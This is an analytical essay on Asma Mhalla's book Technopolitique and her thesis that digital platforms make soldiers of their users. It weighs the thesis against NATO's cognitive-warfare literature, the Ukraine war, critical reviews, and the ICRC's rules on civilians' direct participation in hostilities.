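# Asma Mhalla on cognitive warfare and the citizen as soldier

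## Cognitive warfare before 2024 and Mhalla's reading of the war in Ukraine

Cognitive warfare is a military term for attempts by a state or group to change what a population believes and how it thinks and decides. The term came into wider use in NATO and French defence circles around 2020. Asma Mhalla, a French-Tunisian political scientist, has since brought a version of the idea to general readers in France, most fully in her 2024 book *Technopolitique*, where she argues that digital platforms turn their users into soldiers. Much of the vocabulary for that argument existed before she wrote the book, and civilians had already used their phones to take part in the war in Ukraine.

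Mhalla worked in investment banking until 2016, then turned to digital policy. She teaches at Sciences Po and École polytechnique in Paris and belongs to a joint political anthropology laboratory of two French research institutions, the CNRS and the EHESS. A 2023 biography from Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economics conference, describes her field as the power relations between states and technology giants, the governance of social networks, and the geopolitics of AI. That year she presented "CyberPouvoirs", a series on the public radio station France Inter.

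### Four overlapping terms

Hybrid warfare, the broadest term in this debate, is conflict that combines armed force with cyberattacks, economic pressure and manipulation of information, often without declared war. In *Guerre hybride*, Essaïed dates the notion to the early 2000s and its theory to 2007. His list of methods that people now attribute to Russia includes cut undersea cables, poisonings, propaganda and support for separatists, so most of hybrid warfare has little to do with influencing opinion.

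An influence operation is narrower. It is a coordinated, often covert effort to shift opinion or behaviour in a target population. In *Guerre en Ukraine*, VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference, classifies these operations by the actor's behaviour, tools, tactics and resources. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. An influence operation can use plenty of it or none, since a genuine email leaked at the right time may do more damage than a forgery.

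Cognitive warfare is supposed to go deeper than any of this, and *La guerre cognitive* (Pappalardo, 2021) gives the clearest account of how. Pappalardo, a French air force officer, starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast intuition, which is prone to bias, and slow, effortful reasoning. Every decision requires some arbitration between the two. Acting on information affects only the data that feed this process, whereas cognitive warfare targets the arbitration itself. A false story about a candidate, for instance, attacks a belief, but a flood of contradictory stories attacks voters' ability to judge by leaving them too tired or suspicious to weigh any of them.

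The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because the flood also consists of stories. Pappalardo himself is wary of the claim that cognitive warfare is new. He calls the neuroethicist James Giordano's description of the human brain as the battlefield of the twenty-first century debatable, since strategists have always tried to get inside the opponent's head. *Cognitive Warfare in Historical Perspective* (2025) likewise treats cognitive warfare as the latest stage in a development from Second World War propaganda through Cold War psychological operations. In Pappalardo's account, the digital environment has changed, and it now rewards spectacular content over accurate content.

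### Du Cluzel and participatory propaganda

*Cognitive warfare* (Bazalgette and Janin, 2025) traces the first use of the term to Vincent Stewart, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, in 2017. Stewart did not define it. François du Cluzel, a French lieutenant-colonel at NATO's Innovation Hub, tried to define it. The Hub belongs to Allied Command Transformation, which prepares the alliance's future capabilities. The command sponsored du Cluzel's study, written between June and November 2020 (du Cluzel, 2020), but a notice at the front warns readers not to cite its views as an official position.

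Du Cluzel distinguishes cognitive warfare from information warfare, which seeks to control the flow of information and which armies designed mainly to support fighting on the battlefield. Cognitive warfare, he argues, degrades people's capacity to know things. It can accompany a military campaign or proceed without armed forces, and it may never end, because no peace treaty can end it. It attacks trust, whether in elections, institutions, politicians or allies, and every user of modern information technology is a potential target. He wanted NATO to recognise a "human domain" of operations beside air, land, sea, space and cyber.

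The section of the study that matters most for Mhalla is titled "Cognitive Warfare, a participatory propaganda". Du Cluzel describes older propaganda as the work of an organised group whose messages a mass of people received more or less passively. Online, the same people process information and help shape what others take for knowledge, usually without meaning to serve anyone's campaign. Their posts and clicks also reveal a society's anxieties and beliefs, which an adversary can study to build a message that fits them. Users then pass the message on, and their reactions provide more data.

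Du Cluzel's example of the data side is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that profiled individual voters to aim political advertising at them. The case is good evidence that a firm can gather such data and use it politically, but much weaker evidence that the advertising changed how anyone voted, and du Cluzel moves rather quickly from the first point to the second. The observation about sharing is better supported, since it depends only on the fact that people forward things.

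This is close to Mhalla's later claim, but in du Cluzel's account the individual "becomes the weapon" rather than a soldier. Unlike a weapon, a soldier normally has a side and intentions. Du Cluzel's participants are mostly unwitting, and it is not obvious that "soldier" is the right word for someone who is unaware of the war.

The Innovation Hub and the École nationale supérieure de cognitique, an engineering school in Bordeaux, held NATO's first scientific meeting on cognitive warfare on 21 June 2021. The proceedings, *Cognitive Warfare* (Claverie, Prébot and Du Cluzel, eds., 2021), define the term as the meeting point of cyberpsychology, online influence and the use of neuroscience as a weapon. The purpose is to alter how people perceive and reason about the world, and so to steer their decisions. In the foreword, General Philippe Montocchio counts information warfare among the means of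 hybrid conflict and describes cognitive warfare as the most accomplished form of manipulation so far, in which the human brain becomes the theatre of operations. Cyberattacks and information campaigns are ways of reaching the brain. Montocchio also asks whether an alliance of democracies could officially adopt disinformation as a response, and leaves the question open.

NATO has since described cognitive warfare more broadly. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2025) includes machine cognition among the targets and treats psychological and information operations as capabilities that armies use within cognitive warfare, which it says "is the fight itself". Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026) repeats the phrase and complains that people still use the term as a new name for propaganda or disinformation. The complaint is fair, but the phrase adds to the confusion, because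 if cognitive warfare is a contest and no longer a kind of act, it is hard to say what falls outside it.

Baptiste Prébot, one of the editors of the Bordeaux proceedings, later measured how loosely authors use the term. In *Cognitive Warfare Index*, Prébot (2026) used a keyword-searching script to sort 187 academic and military sources from 2017 to 2025, then checked the results by hand. A source could fall into several categories. Almost half of the sources (46%) date from 2025.

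| Category | Sources | Share of the 187 |
|---|---|---|
| Informational influence | 84 | 44.9% |
| General concept | 70 | 37.4% |
| Cognitive resilience | 27 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive augmentation | 24 | 12.8% |
| Ethics and law | 10 | 5.3% |
| Neuro-weapons | 7 | 3.7% |
| Other | 3 | 1.6% |

The largest group of authors writes about disinformation, social media and narratives, while more than a third of the sources deal with what the concept means. Neuroscience, which was near the centre of the Bordeaux definition, has become a marginal topic, though its exact share is unclear. Prébot's abstract gives 14.4% for "neuroscientific aspects", but the table gives that figure for resilience. The closest categories in the table are neuro-weapons (3.7%) and augmentation (12.8%), which includes brain-computer interfaces for soldiers.

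The exact shares deserve some caution because Prébot chose the sources himself and acknowledges that the choice was partly subjective. The list of words for informational influence is also broad (it includes "cyber", "influence" and "narrative"), whereas a source had to mention something like directed energy or Havana syndrome to count under neuro-weapons. A different list would probably still show that most people who write about cognitive warfare are writing about information warfare. Prébot suggests that this is partly because so many of them come from political science and international relations.

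### "Ukraine has won the information war"

Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. On 9 March the French-language broadcaster TV5 Monde published an interview with Mhalla under the headline "L'Ukraine a gagné la guerre de l'information" ("Ukraine has won the information war").

The verdict was common that week. The Vibes' *Ukraine dominates social media info war with Russia* (2022), an AFP report of 6 March, quoted analysts who said Kyiv appeared to be winning "so far". The evidence was the attention Ukrainian messages received. President Volodymyr Zelensky's daily video addresses, usually with English subtitles, spread across the world, and government ministries published slick graphics about the army's resistance. Ordinary Ukrainians also contributed a good deal. The Jordan News version of the report describes them posting videos of their forces' successes, which then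 went viral. The Star's *How the US, Ukraine and the media have thrown a wrench* (2022) credited the Ukrainian people and international journalists with outpacing Moscow's messaging.

TV5 Monde's headline does not specify an audience, and its claim is much stronger for some audiences than for others. In Europe and North America it was hard to dispute. Social Europe's *Russia is winning the information war* (2023) granted that the Western public had found Russia's territorial claims absurd, but argued that much of the world did not see the war as a defence of universal norms. Popularity online could also be mistaken for success on the battlefield. Aboudouh (2022), in *Ukraine has won the information war over Russia*, made the same judgement four days before the headline, and warned that tales of Ukrainian heroism could give readers an unrealistic picture of the ground war.

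Russia did not stop either. "Won" was a reasonable description of the first two weeks in the West, but it was a poor forecast. In its review of three years of the war, VIGINUM found that most of the main Russian methods it had observed emerged alongside the invasion.

### Civilians in the digital war

Ukrainian civilians took part in at least three ways, some closer to fighting than others. On 26 February 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, called for volunteers to join an "IT Army". A Telegram channel listed Russian targets, and volunteers in Ukraine and abroad attacked them, mostly by flooding websites with requests until they stopped responding. In March the ministry opened eVorog ("e-Enemy"), a Telegram chatbot through which people could report the position of Russian troops and send photographs or video. Users had to identify themselves through Diia, the state's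 app for official documents, and this helped keep out false reports. A great many people also filmed the war and posted what they saw.

Du Cluzel's picture of unwitting participants fits none of these three activities very well. A volunteer who attacks a Russian website has chosen a side and a target. A villager who reports a column of tanks is passing intelligence to an army, and may put at risk a civilian's protection from attack under the law of war. Only the third activity, filming, resembles participatory propaganda, and many of those filming knew whom they hoped to help. Ukraine is a strong case of citizens behaving somewhat like soldiers, but they did so during an invasion and at their own government's request, so it is a much weaker guide to what a person scrolling through a feed in Lyon is doing.

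Recent research says more about the effects of images than about those of hacking. Thomopoulou (2025), in *Cognitive Warfare Dynamics*, counts cyber militias and civilian groups among the actors that seek strategic effects at low cost and with wide reach, sometimes in coordination with a state and sometimes alone. Neither this account of their aims nor a website going offline for an afternoon is enough to establish whether the IT Army's attacks changed anything at the front.

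IRIS (2025), a French institute for international relations, notes that soldiers share high-definition video from the front almost live, so people at home see the fighting uncensored and the battlefield seems transparent. But much of this footage is violent enough to provoke strong emotional reactions, and Russian disinformation campaigns rely heavily on fake videos. People used to raw clips from unknown soldiers are presumably easier to reach with a forged one.

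In a 2025 research dossier from SFSIC, the French learned society for communication studies, Olivier Arifon examines the organisations that turn openly available material from the war into legal evidence. They have to collect it as fast as the war moves, for courts that work far more slowly, while citizens at the scene also face risks. In the same dossier, Vitaly Buduchev studies the Russian side through the Telegram account of the war reporter Alexander Sladkov. Sladkov's close relationship with contributors and followers makes the reporting more credible to them, and the links in the posts keep readers within a circle of accounts that support the Russian army. Participation therefore served the invader's propaganda as well. DFRLab's *How Ukraine fights Russian disinformation* (2024) had drawn a contrast more flattering to Ukraine, comparing it to a beehive and Russia to a mammoth, but it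 relied on interviews with nearly two dozen Ukrainian practitioners, who were describing their own side's work.

When Mhalla wrote about the war in Ukraine that autumn, her example was Elon Musk's company SpaceX and its satellite internet service, Starlink. *Musk 3t* (Mhalla, 2022), first published in the review Le Grand Continent on 18 October, does not mention the IT Army, the chatbot or civilian footage. Musk had supplied Starlink at the Ukrainian government's request and with Washington's approval. Starlink gave Ukraine connections that Russian sabotage could not easily cut, which were vital for military logistics and for coordinating action on the ground. On 14 October, Musk said that SpaceX could no longer pay for the service. The company put the cost at $20 million a month and asked the Pentagon to cover the next year.

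Mhalla took the episode as a sign that the Pentagon and Musk depended on each other, since the Pentagon needed his network and he needed its money. She argued that American technology giants are on a continuum with the American state and serve as its technological auxiliaries in war, while the state keeps the last word through law, contracts and subsidies. She therefore rejected the popular idea that such companies are "parallel states". Starlink also showed the problem with dual-use technology, which serves both civilians and armies. She found that the two uses were not yet distinct and called for institutions to separate them, with different rules for control and funding.

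The auxiliaries in this essay are SpaceX, Microsoft, Palantir and Google. Users are mainly a source of data, which Musk's planned "everything app" would capture continuously. Mhalla later extended the argument from companies to users in Politique Internationale's *Du bon usage de la technologie*, where she combines dual use with the power to aim a message at ever smaller targets.

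## The 2024 book: how platforms are said to turn users into soldiers

Mhalla's essay on Starlink treated users mainly as a source of data. *Technopolitique* (Mhalla, 2024), which Éditions du Seuil published on 23 February 2024, calls them soldiers in its subtitle, *Comment la technologie fait de nous des soldats* ("How technology makes soldiers of us"). According to the publisher's description of the thesis, extremely fast technologies that are both civilian and military make a soldier of each of us "whether we like it or not", and our brains have become the ultimate battlefield.

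The second claim was already familiar, since Montocchio had described the brain as a theatre of operations in 2021. Mhalla needs to present citizens both as a battlefield where other people fight and as soldiers who fight themselves, and much of the difficulty in her argument comes from moving between these two images.

Most of the book is about companies and states. Several of the eleven chapters in the Italian edition, *Tecnopolitica* (Mhalla, 2025), deal with semiconductors, AI on the battlefield, surveillance and the American state. The two chapters on social networks and cognitive warfare take up 36 of roughly 260 pages. The citizen-soldier returns in the last chapter as part of the remedy.

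In the introduction, Mhalla describes the book as a political vision, "necessarily subjective", and accepts the risk of being wrong. She also changes the meaning of "technopolitics", the word in the title. From about 2010, English-speaking authors used it for citizens' use of digital tools, above all social networks, to mobilise and gain power. Mhalla uses it for the study of large political and ideological systems. The older usage, in which users gain power, is almost the reverse of her subtitle.

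### The argument, step by step

Suppose Camille, a student in Lille who follows a foreign war closely, sees a fabricated video of soldiers firing on an ambulance. She is furious, and within seconds she shares it with her 400 followers. Mhalla's argument covers each part of this episode, but it mixes observations with inferences and, at the end, a metaphor.

The argument starts from speed and dual use. In the Politique Internationale interview, Mhalla describes a "technological shock" in which everything accelerates while the civilian and military spheres interact constantly. Much of this is observable, since armies in Ukraine and Gaza use many of the latest technologies, and Camille's phone shows war footage and dance videos in the same feed. But Mhalla stretches "dual" to cover the public and the private, and the individual and society. In an earlier interview, Souveraine Tech's *L'État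 n'est plus stratège depuis longtemps mais fait du management de programme*, she gave dual use another meaning, in which people grow used to a technology at home, its convenience numbs their political judgement, and it ends up in political and police use.

That is a plausible claim about habit, but a technology with two uses does not necessarily merge the people who use it. Hikers and armies navigate by the same GPS satellites, and the hikers are still civilians. That no line remains between civilian and soldier is an inference that depends on the later steps of the argument.

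Mhalla takes the idea of speed from Paul Virilio, a French philosopher who developed it before digital technology was widespread. She credits him with the theory that a "dictatorship of the instantaneous" prevents people from stepping back and makes their thinking shallower. CREOGN (2024), the research centre of the French gendarmerie's officer school, supports the claim about spread. It cites the World Health Organization's comparison, in which manipulated information spreads faster and more widely, like pathogens in an epidemic. Camille can therefore see the video before any newsroom has checked it. She would not necessarily have judged it better in a slower medium, since readers of printed newspapers also believed invented atrocities.

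Micro-targeting, the use of personal data to aim messages at individuals or very small groups, explains why the video reached Camille in particular. Mhalla told Politique Internationale that analysts used to work with population segments or whole organisations. Today, she said, the individual is "almost stripped naked" and those with access to the data are becoming "almost entomologists". She would worry less if only advertisers did this, but others use the same data to influence people's political views and their social and cultural choices.

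Firms do gather such data, but as with Cambridge Analytica, this does not prove that the data helped persuade anyone, as Mhalla's phrase "the target is reached" tends to imply. Camille also need not have been targeted deliberately. An influence operation might have chosen people with her interests, but the platform might equally have shown her more war footage because she watches it to the end. In the second case, the forger only had to upload the file, and a commercial system selected her.

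To explain the next step, attention, Mhalla borrows the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's term "impulse capitalism", an economy that feeds on immediate urges. She pictures users gorging on information. Others have since supplied firmer evidence about the reward. *Réseaux sociaux utilisateurs sous influence* (2026), from the French human rights league (LDH), reports that social networks make toxic content (personal attacks, denigration, obscenities) and negative content more viral. People who post it gain standing faster because other users become more likely to follow them. Camille's angry caption may bring her new followers, probably more than a cautious one would.

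This is the best-supported part of the argument, and it does not require a war. In *Cognitive warfare and technological dependence*, which appeared on the same day as Mhalla's book, Cegarra (2024) makes the military connection by arguing that dependence on technology, at home and at work, enables and facilitates cognitive warfare. That would make Camille easier to attack, but would not by itself make her a combatant.

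The last step in Mhalla's argument before the user concerns companies that act in war and diplomacy, which she calls Big Tech. She uses the term Big States for states that work closely with these companies and use their tools for power. In the interview, her example closest to diplomacy is Sam Altman's 2023 world tour to promote ChatGPT. She also notes that audiences listen to Elon Musk as they would to a ruler. The publisher's presentation of her book goes further and describes the digital giants of the United States, China and Russia as positioning themselves as "armed wings" of their countries.

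The observation about contracts is better supported now than it was in 2024. Ifri's *Le virage militaire de la tech*, a study from the French institute of international relations, finds that American technology firms from Google to Anthropic are signing more and more contracts with the Pentagon. A few people in the industry have also become soldiers in the ordinary sense. The study's cover photograph shows four new lieutenant-colonels taking the oath in Detachment 201, a US Army unit that commissions technology executives as reserve officers.

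None of this explains Camille's feed. The company that shows her the video may also sell services to an army, but that contract does not make the recommendation a military act. Mhalla's concept of Total Technology connects the two. It is the idea that technology carries a total political and ideological project because of its will to unlimited power and control. Technology has no will, so in practice the will must belong to companies and states. If they share a project, a feed and a defence contract are parts of one system, but the connection is much weaker if they mostly pursue profit and security separately, sometimes against each other. The argument depends heavily here on Total Technology, which is an interpretation.

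The last step in the argument concerns the user. La Tribune's headline for an April 2024 interview attributes to Mhalla the claim that the individual, until now a simple consumer and producer of data, "potentially becomes a target". That is a fair inference from micro-targeting and attention capture, at least where somebody is deliberately targeting people. It is also fair to infer that Camille participates, because her 400 followers saw the forgery through her, but calling her a "soldier" is a metaphor.

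Mhalla's French publisher says in its presentation that technology makes soldiers of everyone, while her Italian publisher, describing *Tecnopolitica*, says only that Big Tech's pervasiveness "can" turn us into soldiers enlisted in an invisible war. The more cautious wording is much easier to defend.

### Play, conspiracy and moderation

The chapter on social networks covers the arbitrary power of platforms, then the militarisation of the networks, and then the "splinternet", the division of the internet into rival blocs, which Mhalla treats as a return of ideological struggle. A network can become an object of military rivalry while its users remain civilians, so this chapter alone does not show that platforms turn users into soldiers. The next chapter, on cognitive warfare in democracies, discusses the militarisation of minds.

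TikTok shows why espionage and influence need separating. When Politique Internationale asked how the technological shock had entered the military sphere, Mhalla mentioned the war of influence and recalled that Washington had denounced TikTok as a spy in the service of China. That accusation comes from a rival government and concerns espionage. An app could both take data from Camille's phone and show her content meant to influence her, but evidence of the spying would not be evidence of the influence operation.

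Mhalla calls play a weapon of war, and influencers are her clearest example of how it might work. She says they begin in a small circle, with "a fairly playful side", and then expand their reach very quickly, with "less avowed aims". She does not name any of them in the interview, but a case from outside her work fits her description well. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes influencers aboard a ship captured by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. They filmed visiting fighters dancing and singing victory songs, and interviewed the captive crew about wanting to see their families again. Millions watched on TikTok and YouTube, particularly in the Middle East and Asia. The crew's release in 2025 gave the Houthis a chance to revive the stories.

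The journal presents the videos as part of a Houthi strategy that shapes how viewers interpret the war. In this case an armed group did use entertainment for its own purposes, so play as a weapon is more than a figure of speech. But the influencer who boards the ship is obviously different from the teenager who watches the dance.

La Grande Conversation's *S'informer sur les réseaux sociaux* (2026) finds a similar difference in the Gaza war. It argues that large platforms and "small" influencers control how people interpret events, so a digital democracy in which everyone speaks on equal terms is a myth. Political forces meanwhile exploit fear and hatred. If that is right, Camille's share helps spread the video but matters far less than the accounts that frame the war for a large audience. A phrase such as "each of us" hides this difference.

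Conspiracy movements raise another problem, because their members are often fellow citizens. Mhalla asks whether a "conspiracist international" could become a powder keg for insurrection. The French defence ministry's digital library summarises this side of her book as a study of how new technologies disturb democracy by spreading extreme ideas. Committed members of such a movement resemble soldiers more than Camille does, because they choose a cause and recruit for it, but that cause may be unrelated to any foreign power.

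A government that treats information as a matter of national security, and false stories as attacks, has a reason to watch the citizens who repeat those stories. In Politique Internationale, Mhalla warns that democratic societies may be tempted by cheap mass surveillance that undermines fundamental freedoms, and her book's introduction includes a section on the drift "towards militarised democracies". She is partly criticising militarisation when she writes about it, though the subtitle alone does not show this.

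Mhalla also calls moderation a dead end in the book. The reason she gives in the interview is milder: moderation is "sometimes a biased act", so people have to rely on their own knowledge. Bias is a good reason to want clear rules and appeals, but it is far from proof that moderation is a dead end. Delay may be the more serious weakness in Camille's case, because removing the video the next morning would not help the people who saw it overnight, though it would protect everyone who had not yet seen it.

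### Five meanings of "soldier"

"Soldier" can refer to at least five roles here. Most of Mhalla's statements fit the division below fairly easily, though the division is not hers.

| Role | What the person does | Closest statement in Mhalla's work | Camille |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Receives a message that someone has aimed | The individual "potentially becomes a target" | Yes, if anyone aimed the video |
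| Unwitting relay | Passes on a message without knowing its purpose | Soldiers "whether we like it or not" | Yes |
| Supplier of data | Leaves traces that others analyse | The individual is "almost stripped naked" | Yes |
| Volunteer fighter | Knowingly acts for one side | Influencers with "less avowed aims" | No |
| Trained defender | Learns to recognise and resist manipulation | The citizen-soldier and the "human iron dome" | Not yet |

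People can be targets, relays or suppliers of data without intending to be. Most of Mhalla's evidence about platforms concerns these roles, which together describe a large share of smartphone users. "Soldier" is also furthest from its usual meaning in these roles, because someone whom an army bombs, tricks or spies on is normally its victim.

By contrast, the word "soldier" fits volunteer fighters well, but Mhalla's work offers little evidence of them. Influencers come closest, though a sponsor may be secretly paying them. Ukraine's IT Army would have been a far better example.

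"Whether we like it or not" suggests that users are conscripts, but conscripts know that they are in an army and which one. Camille does not know who made the video, and might be appalled to find out. If she had recognised the forgery and shared it anyway to help her side, she would have been a volunteer, though her followers would have seen the same post. Counting shares therefore cannot show how many users are fighting, because it does not reveal what they knew.

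### The citizen-soldier as a remedy

The citizen-soldier takes on a different meaning in the last chapter. Mhalla starts with institutions, considering shared governance of technology, new rights, and whether Big Tech should count as public infrastructure. She then proposes a "symbiotic democracy", using symbiosis to mean an organic fusion of things that survive and evolve together, which she considers more radical and more dangerous than a simple overlap. This political programme includes both the citizen-soldier and a citizen army. The chapter ends with perpetual war and the "human iron dome".

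Iron Dome is the Israeli system that intercepts rockets in flight. In the human version, citizens replace the interceptors and stop a manipulation from spreading. Camille would be part of the dome if she chose not to share the video. This citizen-soldier is a trained defender, so Mhalla uses the same military vocabulary for the harm platforms do to people and for the civic duty that would protect them. That may help to rouse readers, but it also makes it hard to tell whether she wants fewer soldiers or better ones. In a war without end, they would also have to serve indefinitely.

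The chapter on cognitive warfare ends with two less military terms. Cognitive freedom is the freedom to form one's own thoughts, and cognitive security is the protection of a population's thinking from manipulation. The two can conflict. A state that filtered Camille's feed might spare her the forgery, but it would be deciding what she could think about. A habit of checking what she sees gives her some security without giving the state that control, which is a better argument for training citizens than the complaint that moderators are biased.

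The training Mhalla describes in Politique Internationale is quite modest. She advises people to "cool off" by waiting a few seconds before reacting to a piece of content and questioning its validity, source and intention. She calls the general discipline cognitive hygiene. Camille could ask who first posted the video and what they wanted from her. She will rarely detect a competent forgery in a few seconds, but she may notice that she can't tell whether the video is real and decide not to share it, which is probably where most of the benefit comes from.

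Mhalla prefers this to rationing screens, which she doubts is technically practicable. She wants young people to learn how digital tools can deceive them and which platforms deserve more trust. She admits that social inequality makes this harder, because some young people are much more exposed than others. She also considers European regulation essential, though she thinks it started very late and is still too fragmented. Much of any improvement would have to come from regulation, because Camille's pause does not change the system that rewards the next person for posting in anger.

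The language of combat in these remedies comes largely from the philosopher Virilio. Mhalla quotes his view that technology "can only progress through our struggles" and concludes that people must learn to fight so as not to be manipulated. The war she means here is "against technology", whereas in the publisher's account of the book the rivals are states and the companies that serve them. A citizen who follows her advice is resisting a habit and a product design, and would do the same whether the video came from a foreign intelligence service or a teenager looking for followers.

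## Objections to calling users soldiers

Dominique Boullier, a French sociologist who studies digital technology, reviewed *Technopolitique* in the online journal AOC on 17 April 2024. His title, "Technopolitique ou l'art de la pêche au gros", compares the book to big-game fishing. The essayist Irénée Régnauld published a critique in the online magazine LVSL on 16 May, under a title about a democracy of "us against them". He pointed readers to it the next day in *About Mais où va le Web*, the index of a blog he has run since 2014.

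According to an encyclopaedia entry on Mhalla that summarises both reviews, Boullier finds little investigation in the book and a "hyperbolic style", full of "hyper", "big" and "meta" without precise definitions. He also finds its treatment of economics, technology and international affairs inconsistent. Régnauld objects that Mhalla is reluctant to name the people, companies and governments responsible, which leaves a very general "us" facing a very general "them".

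Mhalla finished the book before either review appeared, and she does not mention the reviewers in her interview with Politique Internationale. Her side of the dispute therefore has to come from what she wrote and said on other occasions.

### Inflated terms and missing culprits

Boullier's point about vocabulary can be checked against the contents list of the Italian edition, which includes hyperspeed, hyper-personalisation, hyperwar and hyperpower. In the interview, Mhalla adds "meta-platforms". She does explain what she means by Big States, symbiosis and Total Technology. But she defines Total Technology as technology that carries a "total" political project, which repeats the word it should explain, and by hyperspeed she means that everything is accelerating. Two careful readers could apply these definitions to the same app and disagree about whether it qualifies. This is also a problem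 for the word "soldier", because users are supposedly enlisted through these technologies.

Mhalla responds to the criticism that the book lacks investigation in her introduction, where she says that it is not an expert's technical study and admits that her vision is subjective. This is a fair answer to readers who wanted fieldwork, but a weaker one to readers who doubt her thesis. Calling the thesis a vision does not support it, because the claim that platforms turn people into soldiers is partly a claim about what platforms do.

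She also says she wants to avoid apocalyptic tones and calm irrational fears, so that people reason instead of being afraid. The book's marketing did not help with this, since a notice included in Pignier's round-up of new books (*Parutions récentes*, 2023) calls the thesis "disturbing" and says that the new world order is at stake.

Régnauld's complaint about names is somewhat too broad, because Mhalla does name people. In Politique Internationale she names Elon Musk, Sam Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and Microsoft, and about a dozen pages of her book concern "the Musk system". However, she names them mostly as examples of power, and it remains unclear which of them did what to the user. The grammatical subject of her subtitle is "technology". In the notice that Pignier reproduces, Big Tech and Big State merge into a two-headed Leviathan with a desire for limitless power, and the question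 of who governs the companies stays open. Voters can remove a minister and courts can fine a company, but they can do little about an actor described so abstractly.

Mhalla tells her interviewer that "us" means "the democratic society". She contrasts it with techno-authoritarian Russia and China, and in some respects India, and says that safeguards still exist in places such as France. Two years after his review, Régnauld (2026) gave a reason to distrust this sort of contrast in *La sommation technologique*, though there he is criticizing the European debate in general. He opens with US vice-president J.D. Vance lecturing the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, then calls his own opening too convenient. He argues that the drama of rival powers exaggerates their confrontation and hides their agreement that everything should become digital. Denouncing American technology also encourages Europeans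 to believe that the problem comes from elsewhere. His counterexample is that French police officers already use facial recognition on their phones illegally.

This criticism applies only partly to Mhalla, who devotes much of her book to American surveillance and worries about what democracies are becoming. But her remark about French safeguards seems complacent given Régnauld's example.

### What the law of war says about users

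In an armed conflict, enemy forces may attack soldiers but not civilians. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out criteria for direct participation in its 2009 guidance, and an act must meet all of them to qualify.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from direct attack. Direct causation means that the act causes this harm in one step, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does. The link to a party, which lawyers call belligerent nexus, means that the act's specific purpose is to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

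| Person | Threshold of harm | Direct causation | Link to a party | Loses protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares propaganda | No | No | Usually not | No |
| Reports troop positions | Yes, if the report helps an attack | Yes, if it feeds a specific operation | Yes | Often, during the act |
| Volunteer hacker | Only if the attack harms a military target or protected people or objects | Depends on the attack | Usually | Depends on the attack |

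Camille, the student in Lille who shared the forged ambulance video, is far from being a direct participant in the fighting under the ICRC's guidance. It treats political propaganda as helping to sustain a war only indirectly, even when people know exactly whom they are helping. (Inciting others to commit atrocities can be a crime, but that is a separate matter.) Camille does not know whom the video helps, and the guidance concludes that even a driver who is unaware that the vehicle contains a bomb remains protected from direct attack. Mhalla's publisher says that we are soldiers "whether we like it or not", but under the ICRC's guidance civilians do not lose their protection for taking part unwittingly in this way.

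A villager who sends an army the position of a tank column so that its artillery can fire is a much clearer case. The ICRC lists transmitting tactical targeting information as an example of sufficient harm. If the villager instead uploads a photograph of the tanks to an archive a week later, the causal link is probably missing.

Volunteer hackers are the hardest to classify. Knocking a bank's website offline for an afternoon may annoy thousands of people without affecting any military operation, whereas disabling an army's communications would clearly count as military action. Membership of a group such as Ukraine's IT Army is not enough to classify a hacker, because its volunteers attacked, or at least could have attacked, both kinds of target.

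Even the villager and the second hacker are civilians in law, not soldiers. They temporarily lose their protection without gaining a soldier's rights, so an enemy who captures them can generally prosecute them for acts that a soldier could lawfully commit. "Soldier" loosely describes the danger they are in, but it does not fit the person who shares propaganda at all. The ICRC's guidance is not binding, and the United States has not accepted all of it, but the disagreements concern people much closer to the fighting than Camille.

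Mhalla's best reply, again built from her text, is that she is writing about politics. Her argument doesn't depend on Camille becoming a lawful target, and a word in a subtitle changes nobody's legal status. She could add that dual-use technology has brought these activities closer together, since the villager can watch a forged video and report a tank on the same phone within a minute. That is true, but it seems to me a reason for more careful words, because the villager needs to know that reporting the tank is dangerous in a way that watching the video isn't.

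### Dissent as enemy action

Calling citizens soldiers can change how a government treats its critics, even though the metaphor has no legal effect. Suppose France is considering whether to send weapons to a country at war. Thousands of people oppose the plan online, and accounts run by a hostile state repost their slogans. In an ordinary political debate, others would have to answer the opponents' arguments. But if every citizen is also a soldier in an information war, these opponents begin to look like deserters who relay the enemy's messages, and it becomes tempting to question their loyalty instead of asking whether they are right.

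Security powers can grow in the same way. France's law of 25 July 2024 on foreign interference allowed the intelligence services, on an experimental basis, to use algorithms that scan connection data to look for signs of interference. Until then they could use this technique only against terrorism. Legislators could point to real cases of interference, so war language did not necessarily produce the law, but it makes such extensions easier to justify and harder to end. Because the war in Mhalla's last chapter is perpetual, it would never reach the point at which emergency powers are supposed to end.

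The French army has its own reasons for caution. In *Convaincre pour vaincre*, a study for Ifri, Bansept (2026) describes the Algerian war as both the laboratory of French psychological action and its founding trauma. Officers such as Charles Lacheroy and Roger Trinquier developed theories of how to fight a revolutionary movement, but the army set these theories aside after 1962 and "psychological warfare" became a taboo term. Bansept, a colonel who in 2026 took command of the CIAE, the joint military centre that carries out influence operations, nonetheless wants the armed forces to accept that perceptions have a leading role in war.

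He nevertheless proposes a limit: the army should act on the adversary and protect civil society without influencing it. He bases this on a distinction between influence, which leads people to do something freely, and interference, which is usually covert and violates a country's sovereignty. He then asks whether France's own offensive operations might be the kind of interference it accuses Russia of. He answers that France acts in self-defence, within the law, and without lying.

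Bansept admits that this line blurs in practice. In 2021 General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, replaced the old sequence of peace, crisis and war with competition, contestation and confrontation, in which competition is the normal state. Bansept concludes that no clear threshold remains between legitimate influence and confrontation, and that democracies have to accept this. This is uncomfortable because civil liberties depend on such thresholds. His rule about civil society is also hard to apply online, where a French-language message meant for an adversary's supporters in West Africa can reach French voters within minutes.

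Mhalla, a political scientist, wants a citizen army, but the colonel in charge of influence operations treats citizens as civilians whom the army should protect and leave alone.

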